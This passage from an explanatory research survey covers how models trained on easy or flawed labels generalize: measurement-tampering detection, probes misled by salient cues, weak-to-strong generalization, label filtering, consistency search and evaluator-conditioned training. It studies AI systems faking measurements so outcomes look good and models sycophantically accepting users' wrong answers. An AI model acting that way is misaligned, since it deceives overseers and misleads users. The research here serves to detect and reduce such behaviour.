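- Editing tasks ask whether a passage meets a certain condition. The measurements look for changes that should follow if it does, but other edits can produce similar changes.
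- Programming tasks ask whether a function is correct, and the measurements are its test results. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer, and the untrusted set includes wrong functions that pass every test.

The evaluation of each method used only held-out examples where all the measurements were positive. AUROC here is the probability that an example with a good outcome gets a higher score than one where something made the measurements falsely positive. A method that had learned only to predict the measurements would give both kinds of example high scores and have an AUROC near 0.5, unless it was more confident about one kind than the other.

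The simplest methods trained a model or a probe on the trusted set and relied on it to generalize. On the stories, probes trained this way scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the faked profits above the real ones. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so lack of ability doesn't explain the low scores. The probes trained on easy labels had learned something other than the truth. A score below 0.5 doesn't look like plain prediction of the measurements either, so a learner can evidently end up with a third rule that the experimenter never specified.

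Other methods also used the untrusted examples, with their measurements but without true labels. One of the best relied on failed tampering, which has probably occurred when two measurements are positive and the third is negative. The method trains a probe to recognize such contradictions, then uses it to look for signs of tampering in examples where every measurement is positive. On the diamond programs it reached 0.93 with a model of only 350 million parameters. Four methods beat the simple ones on this dataset, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any of the four performed nearly as well as a probe trained on true labels.

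Looking for contradictions was also the best approach on the stories, though far from perfect, and it beat the simple methods on the editing tasks. Nothing beat the simple methods on the programming tasks. That result is hard to interpret because the 2-billion-parameter model used there was poor at telling correct functions from wrong ones that passed the tests, even with true labels. It may have learned the wrong rule, or it may have been bad at reading code.

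### Features more salient than truth

The rival rules so far predict an output or a measurement. A probe may also react to a more prominent feature of the text that is unrelated to the correct answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* with a probe trained on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They compared it with several methods that use no correct labels, such as searching the activations for a direction that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores.

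For the mathematics test, Canavan and colleagues took GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was better. They added a distraction to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra punctuation, and in a third it was rewritten in the past or future tense. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion, less than 5 with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The researchers think the professor's opinion did the most harm because it is the most salient of the three to the model.

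The professor's opinion resembles the worked solutions that misled a supervisor in an earlier example. A learner that prefers low-degree rules would correctly ignore those solutions, but the probes mostly did worse. This fits better with the idea that a probe can rely on a strongly represented feature even when doing so makes the rule no simpler. The comparison isn't exact, because in ordinary text a professor's agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. The model may have learned this during pretraining, and it had no information showing that the experimenters had randomly picked which answer the professor agreed with.

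For the political test, Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a collection of public statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. Each statement also had a label for its political leaning, which was uncorrelated with its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. The only exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the model's activations. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, every method correctly followed political leaning.

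This failure is striking, but LIAR is a less controlled test than the mathematics problems. Both tests used probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which may lack the information needed to judge an obscure claim about a state budget, and a probe can't recover information the model doesn't have. The mathematics test gave the model the same problems with and without the professor, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

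Strictly speaking, neither test has a rival rule that fits the easy data the way forgetting the carry does. Number comparisons don't mention professors or politicians, so the easy labels neither support nor contradict a rule based on them. A probe could track truth on number comparisons and political leaning on political statements without contradicting any training label.

In a third test, Canavan and colleagues asked the methods to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons did well with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scoring 0.87. None of the other methods scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the available examples were safe, as a developer would expect in practice. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67.

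### Confidence where there is no answer

Some questions have no true answer that everyone should accept, and a good method should give them scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about what the law or society ought to be like, worded so that nobody could mark any of them objectively right or wrong. They measured how much of the total spread of scores came from within the mathematics:

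relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G stands for the scores on mathematics and X for the scores on an equal mixture of mathematics and political claims. If a method scores mathematics and political claims the same way, the result is 50%. If it gives correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and every political claim the same score halfway between, the result is 100%.

Every method without correct labels for these questions stayed below 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes two kinds of failure. Some methods that used no labels learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood. Others treated political claims as ordinary facts, and one of these, which repeatedly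 fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, marked all the politically liberal answers correct.

Canavan and colleagues got better results by training a probe on correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims. This probe's scores for the political claims stayed near the middle. A comparison between two numbers is always true or false, so a probe trained only on such comparisons gets no examples of questions that are neither.

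## What labels on hard problems add

Labels on easy problems fit the true labeling function f* and the supervisor's rule s equally well. A label on a problem in the disagreement set can match only one of them. It is evidence for s if it comes from the supervisor, and for f* if it comes from a reliable checker.

### How far a few labels move the odds

Suppose a learner considers only f* and s, and assumes that each label departs from the underlying rule by accident 5% of the time. A supervisor who forgets the carry labels 37 + 58 "even". That label has probability 0.95 if the labels follow s and 0.05 if they follow f*, so it multiplies the odds for s by

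0.95 / 0.05 = 19

Five such labels multiply the odds by 19⁵ = 2,476,099, or about 2.5 million.

A few supervisor labels on hard problems can outweigh even a strong initial bias toward the truth. If the learner initially assigns f* 1,000 times the probability of s, two supervisor labels on sums that carry reduce the odds to about 3 to 1, and a third makes s about 7 times as likely as f*.

A calculator that labels the same sums "odd" multiplies the odds for f* by 19 each time. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a thorough test suite can take the calculator's place. If the learner can't tell who gave which label, then after m supervisor labels and n checker labels in the disagreement set,

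P(s | labels) / P(f* | labels) = P(s) / P(f*) × 19^(m − n)

Only the difference between m and n matters. If a developer trains this learner on sums that carry, using 100 checked labels mixed with 1,000 of the supervisor's labels, it will learn the supervisor's rule, although it would have learned the truth from the 100 checked labels alone.

The factor of 19 depends on the assumed noise. It would be only 4 if the learner expected accidents 20% of the time.

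### How many hard problems to check

A developer usually doesn't know which hard problems are in the disagreement set. If the two rules differ on a share δ of the hard problems and the developer checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every disagreement is (1 − δ)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ)

| Share of problems on which the rules differ | Checked problems needed |
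|---|---|
| 45% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The top row applies to the forgotten carry if the developer draws from all 10,000 sums. If the developer draws only from sums that require a carry, one sum is enough.

One disagreement multiplies the odds by only 19, so a developer may want several. When the rules differ on 10% of hard problems, the developer needs to check 89 hard problems to have a 95% chance of finding at least five disagreements.

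Choosing hard problems well can reduce the number that need labels. A developer could ask the supervisor and a second model the same hard questions, then check only those on which their answers differ. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested targeted checks of this kind in *Stable but Wrong*. In all 19 runs they selected from a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, a model preferred one region although another was better. True observations chosen for their relevance to that error corrected it more effectively than the same number of general ones. An experiment with an image classifier gave a similar result. But the researchers knew in advance which belief to test, and their method does not find unknown errors.

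### A small model as the supervisor

When the supervisor labels the hard problems, the best-scoring model copies every learnable mistake, as Friedl and colleagues proved in their Theorem 5.1. Real networks often stop short of that. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels from a smaller model, including its mistakes. They call the larger model the student and measure

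share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly recovers 0%.

On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

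The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, and for yes-or-no questions

agreement = supervisor's accuracy + P(both wrong) − P(only the student is wrong)

If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. One possible explanation, from a replication by the AI research group EleutherAI, is that the student's initial odds favor the truth more strongly than the labels favor the supervisor's rule. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) focuses instead on the knowledge each model has that the other lacks, which could explain how a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a supervisor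 with 70%. Other theories, listed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), attribute the student's gains to its greater capacity, stronger regularization, or stopping training early.

Burns and colleagues found some support for the last of these. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on the ChatGPT preferences. But a developer needs correct labels to identify that peak.

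They also trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. They describe this set-up as classic covariate shift, whereas their main experiments are closer to concept shift. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels on easy problems therefore aren't always a good substitute for labels on hard problems, even when the hard labels are flawed.

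### Rewarding the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues reduced imitation by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. This amounts to training the student toward a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

The weight α rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 early in training. For example, the supervisor might label 37 + 58 "even", coded as 1, while the student leans toward "odd", coded as 0. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the student still favors "odd". If the student leans toward "even", the target is 1 and training reinforces the mistake. The method therefore strengthens whatever preference the student already has on hard problems.

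With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student matched the true answers better than it matched its training labels. When the two models were close in size, the method helped little or even hurt.

EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Students outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, which is only weak evidence of a real effect (p = 0.135), although the original experiments had also shown little benefit at this scale. Relabeling the data with the trained student and training again from the start didn't consistently help either. EleutherAI concluded that developers still need a source of truth better than ordinary human supervision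 to verify that a model has generalized as intended.

### How salient the task is to the student

Burns and colleagues suspect that students outperform their supervisors when the task is already salient to them. To make the ChatGPT preferences more salient, they first trained students to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained useful hints.

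Training on the supervisor's labels can make the truth easier to find in a model's activations. On several language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's activations. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on only correct labels gave 82%. So a developer with both kinds of labels might do better to use them in sequence than to mix them.

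Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Their student models had not learned to predict small models during pretraining, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Imitating a human supervisor could then be much easier than imitating a small model.

They added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

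### Mistakes that follow a rule

A less extreme experiment by Burns and colleagues compares systematic errors with random ones. They trained linear probes on a model's representations of science questions. The supervisor probe used only some of the features and the student probe used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, with the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

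They then combined both kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that of the supervisor without the added errors.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for linear models that predict numbers. Let B_s be the supervisor's squared bias, B_0 the student's squared bias before training, and η the strength of a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point. The student's expected squared error is then at least

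B_s / (1 + η)² + η² B_0 / (1 + η)²

The number of labels does not appear in this limit. The error can't fall below B_s when η = 0, or below a quarter of B_s + B_0 when η = 1. If the supervisor's labels are only noisy, the student's estimate has no bias when η = 0.

Their remedy is to have the student redo the labels. They put some of the supervisor's examples into the original strong model's prompt and ask it to answer the other training questions in the same way. In one test, a weak model had to answer like a pirate and wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style from other examples but gave the correct name, Paul Newman.

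This works in their theory because the strong model has already learned the right concept and the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any other concept it has learned. A supervisor who forgets to carry could violate the second condition, because a model trained on many children's arithmetic mistakes may pick up the pattern in the examples and continue it.

Some systematic mistakes are hard to learn from answers alone. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on common algebra errors, such as expanding 2(3x + 4) as 6x + 4. The models learned the misconception when they saw the wrong working step by step, but not when they saw only the wrong final answers, however many examples they received.

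A model trained on a single misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Mixing in correct examples prevented this, even when they made up only 25% of the data. The model then made the mistake where a student with that misconception would make it and solved the other problems correctly. So labels on easy problems helped it learn the supervisor's rule exactly.

These results limit what the odds calculation can predict. Five labels change the odds by a factor of 2.5 million only when the learner already has the supervisor's rule among its candidates. When Liu and colleagues tried to teach models ten misconceptions at once, 5 to 80 examples of each were not enough.

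The training loss does not show when a model is learning mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to make the answers to some GSM8K problems wrong and kept the other answers correct. As they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this mixture, its training loss fell and leveled off, while its true accuracy on the affected problems declined.

The number of errors a supervisor makes is also a poor guide to choosing one. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that train themselves during use, measures how closely errors in the labels coincide with the model's own, because shared errors reinforce the model's existing failures. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyzes students that can reproduce only part of their supervisors' errors. Only that part affects what they learn, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one for a given student. Choosing a supervisor by which errors it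 makes requires some correct labels.

### Discarding suspect labels

A developer who can't correct the supervisor's labels can try to leave out the wrong ones. Hase and colleagues had already found that correct labels on easy problems can work better than labels on hard problems that contain many mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to use a model's internal representations to decide which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess, student models trained on the trusted labels did almost as well as those trained on correct labels, and sometimes better.

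A perfect filter would remove every supervisor label in the disagreement set, so the student's inductive bias would determine which of the two rules it learned. The good results therefore suggest that the students' inductive biases already favored the truth on those tasks.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) also replace some labels in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train a classifier to recognize questions the strong model can answer by itself, and use the strong model's answers as the labels for those questions. This avoids some of the supervisor's mistakes, but the replacement labels also depend on the answers the strong model already tends to give.

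Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence is unreliable. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about, and this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate. A method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* instead starts with problems on which several weak models agree. Both filters fail when the supervisors share a misconception, such as forgetting to carry in arithmetic.

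### Problems with an easy part and a hard part

Some problems contain both an easy clue that the supervisor can use and a hard pattern that only the student can detect. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call these overlapping points. The supervisor uses the clue to label them correctly, and the student can learn the pattern from those labels. The student can then apply the pattern to problems without the clue.

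For example, suppose some addition problems include the total, as in "37 + 58 = 95". The supervisor reads the tens digit, 9, and correctly answers "odd". A student that also uses the two numbers being added can learn from such labels that a carry flips the answer, and can apply this rule when the total is missing.

The labels don't force that conclusion, however, because they also fit the supervisor's full rule, which is now "read the total if it is there, and otherwise add without carrying". Problems with a printed total are easy for this supervisor, so they lie outside the disagreement set. They help only if the student learns the hard pattern even though the easy clue is enough.

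Shin and colleagues state conditions under which this works. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate on problems with only the hard pattern. For problems that share a true label, their bound is

student's error ≤ (share on which student and supervisor differ) + ε − 2cε(1 − r)

The number c measures how well the overlapping problems connect to the hard ones through similar problems. The number r is the sum of the student's disagreements with the supervisor and its unstable answers on correctly labeled overlapping problems. If ε = 0.5, c = 0.9, r = 0.1 and the student differs from the supervisor on half of the hard problems, the student's error is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.81 = 0.19. A student that copies the supervisor everywhere has the supervisor's error rate of 0.5.

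They tested the idea by having a small language model supervise a larger one on 19 datasets, varying the proportion of overlapping problems in the training data. The larger model generally improved as the proportion rose. It could do worse than its supervisor when there were too few overlapping problems, and it approached the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels when there were enough. In simulations, most of the improvement came on problems that contained only the hard pattern.

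The overlapping problems aren't marked in real data, so the researchers have to find them. They treat low confidence from the supervisor as a sign that a problem has only the hard pattern, then look for similar problems among those the supervisor is confident about. This search can be too noisy to help, and it fails when the supervisor has a firm misconception and is just as confident about 37 + 58 as about 34 + 52. Such a supervisor's labels on the remaining hard problems also follow a rule that the student can learn, whereas a supervisor who guesses on those problems adds only noise.

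### Consistency between answers

Answers to different questions constrain one another. For example, 37 + 58 and 40 + 55 both equal 95, so their tens digits must have the same parity. The forgetful supervisor labels the first "even" and the second "odd", so at least one label is wrong. The second label is reliable because 40 + 55 doesn't require a carry, so the correct label for 37 + 58 must also be "odd", and no one has to check that sum directly.

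The constraint has to come from a source that doesn't share the supervisor's mistake. Turning 37 + 58 into 40 + 55 means moving 3 from the second number to the first, and 37 + 3 itself requires a carry. A supervisor who never carries gets 30 instead of 40, then labels 30 + 55 "even", which agrees with the original label. Adding without carrying is also consistent, giving the same result however the numbers are ordered or grouped, so many sensible checks would not expose the mistake.

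Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use consistency instead of outside labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high value of

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α balances the two parts. It starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs contradictions along the way. For arithmetic word problems, one constraint is that two different answers can't both be correct. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones, both for judging solutions to these problems and for recognizing common misconceptions.

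The search favors any labeling that the model finds coherent, even if it isn't the intended one. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun was always labeled "better". Their method did no better than guessing, because that preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. Likewise, if a model can predict the forgetful supervisor's labels from one another as easily as it can the true labels, the score gives little reason to choose the true ones.

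In another of their experiments, five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which the man had written. Their answers never contradicted one another, but only 60% were correct. The algorithm's labels and the correct labels both led to 80% accuracy.

A developer can also use correct labels on easy problems while training for consistency on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained probes to label number comparisons correctly and to give opposite answers to a claim and its denial on the harder task. They also combined many probes, weighting each by its accuracy on the easy task. These combinations sometimes resisted distracting features better than either approach alone, but none did so reliably. The researchers warn that such a method could fail unnoticed where no correct labels exist.

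### Naming the evaluator in the prompt

A supervisor's wrong label is still a correct answer to the question of what that supervisor would say. For example, a supervisor might label the tens digit of 37 + 58 "even" when it is odd. If the training prompt names the supervisor as the evaluator, the label no longer conflicts with the true answer. The developer can then name a better evaluator when using the model.

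Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A 7-billion-parameter model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number w, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
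|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or w, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | w | 1 |

In training, w varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a suggestibility from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, which never appeared in training.

Across nine runs, the model accepted a wrong answer in an average of 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the description. These figures appear to be shares of all problems, so the model without the description accepted nearly every wrong answer. Accuracy was 73.8% with the description and 51.5% without it. Random descriptions didn't help, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. But in three of the nine runs, training didn't overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

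Since w averages 1, a model that can't see w earns the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. Always accepting therefore earns as much reward on average as checking the sum. The description breaks this tie, because rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward whenever w is below 1.

That was the case in half of the training range, so the model had often been rewarded more for truth than for agreement on problems where the two conflict. A supervisor who always forgets the carry never gives such feedback. Harris and colleagues also tested each model during training with w = 0.25, below the training range, to choose which version to keep. Developers could not do this for problems whose answers they don't know.

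In a second experiment, the training data had no examples of the desired behavior. The researchers trained a model on political answers written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, with the viewpoint named in the prompt, then asked it for unbiased answers. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of pairs of opposing questions, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts didn't name the viewpoint. The original model scored 82.0%, so naming the viewpoint only partly prevented the damage from the slanted data.

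Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may describe an evaluator inaccurately, and that the model could learn from the inaccuracy. They also consider that a model might interpret the description of a hypothetical evaluator in terms of the real ones from its training. If every evaluator in training forgot the carry, a model asked to satisfy "an evaluator who never makes mistakes" might still answer "even" for 37 + 58, as the most careful of those evaluators would.
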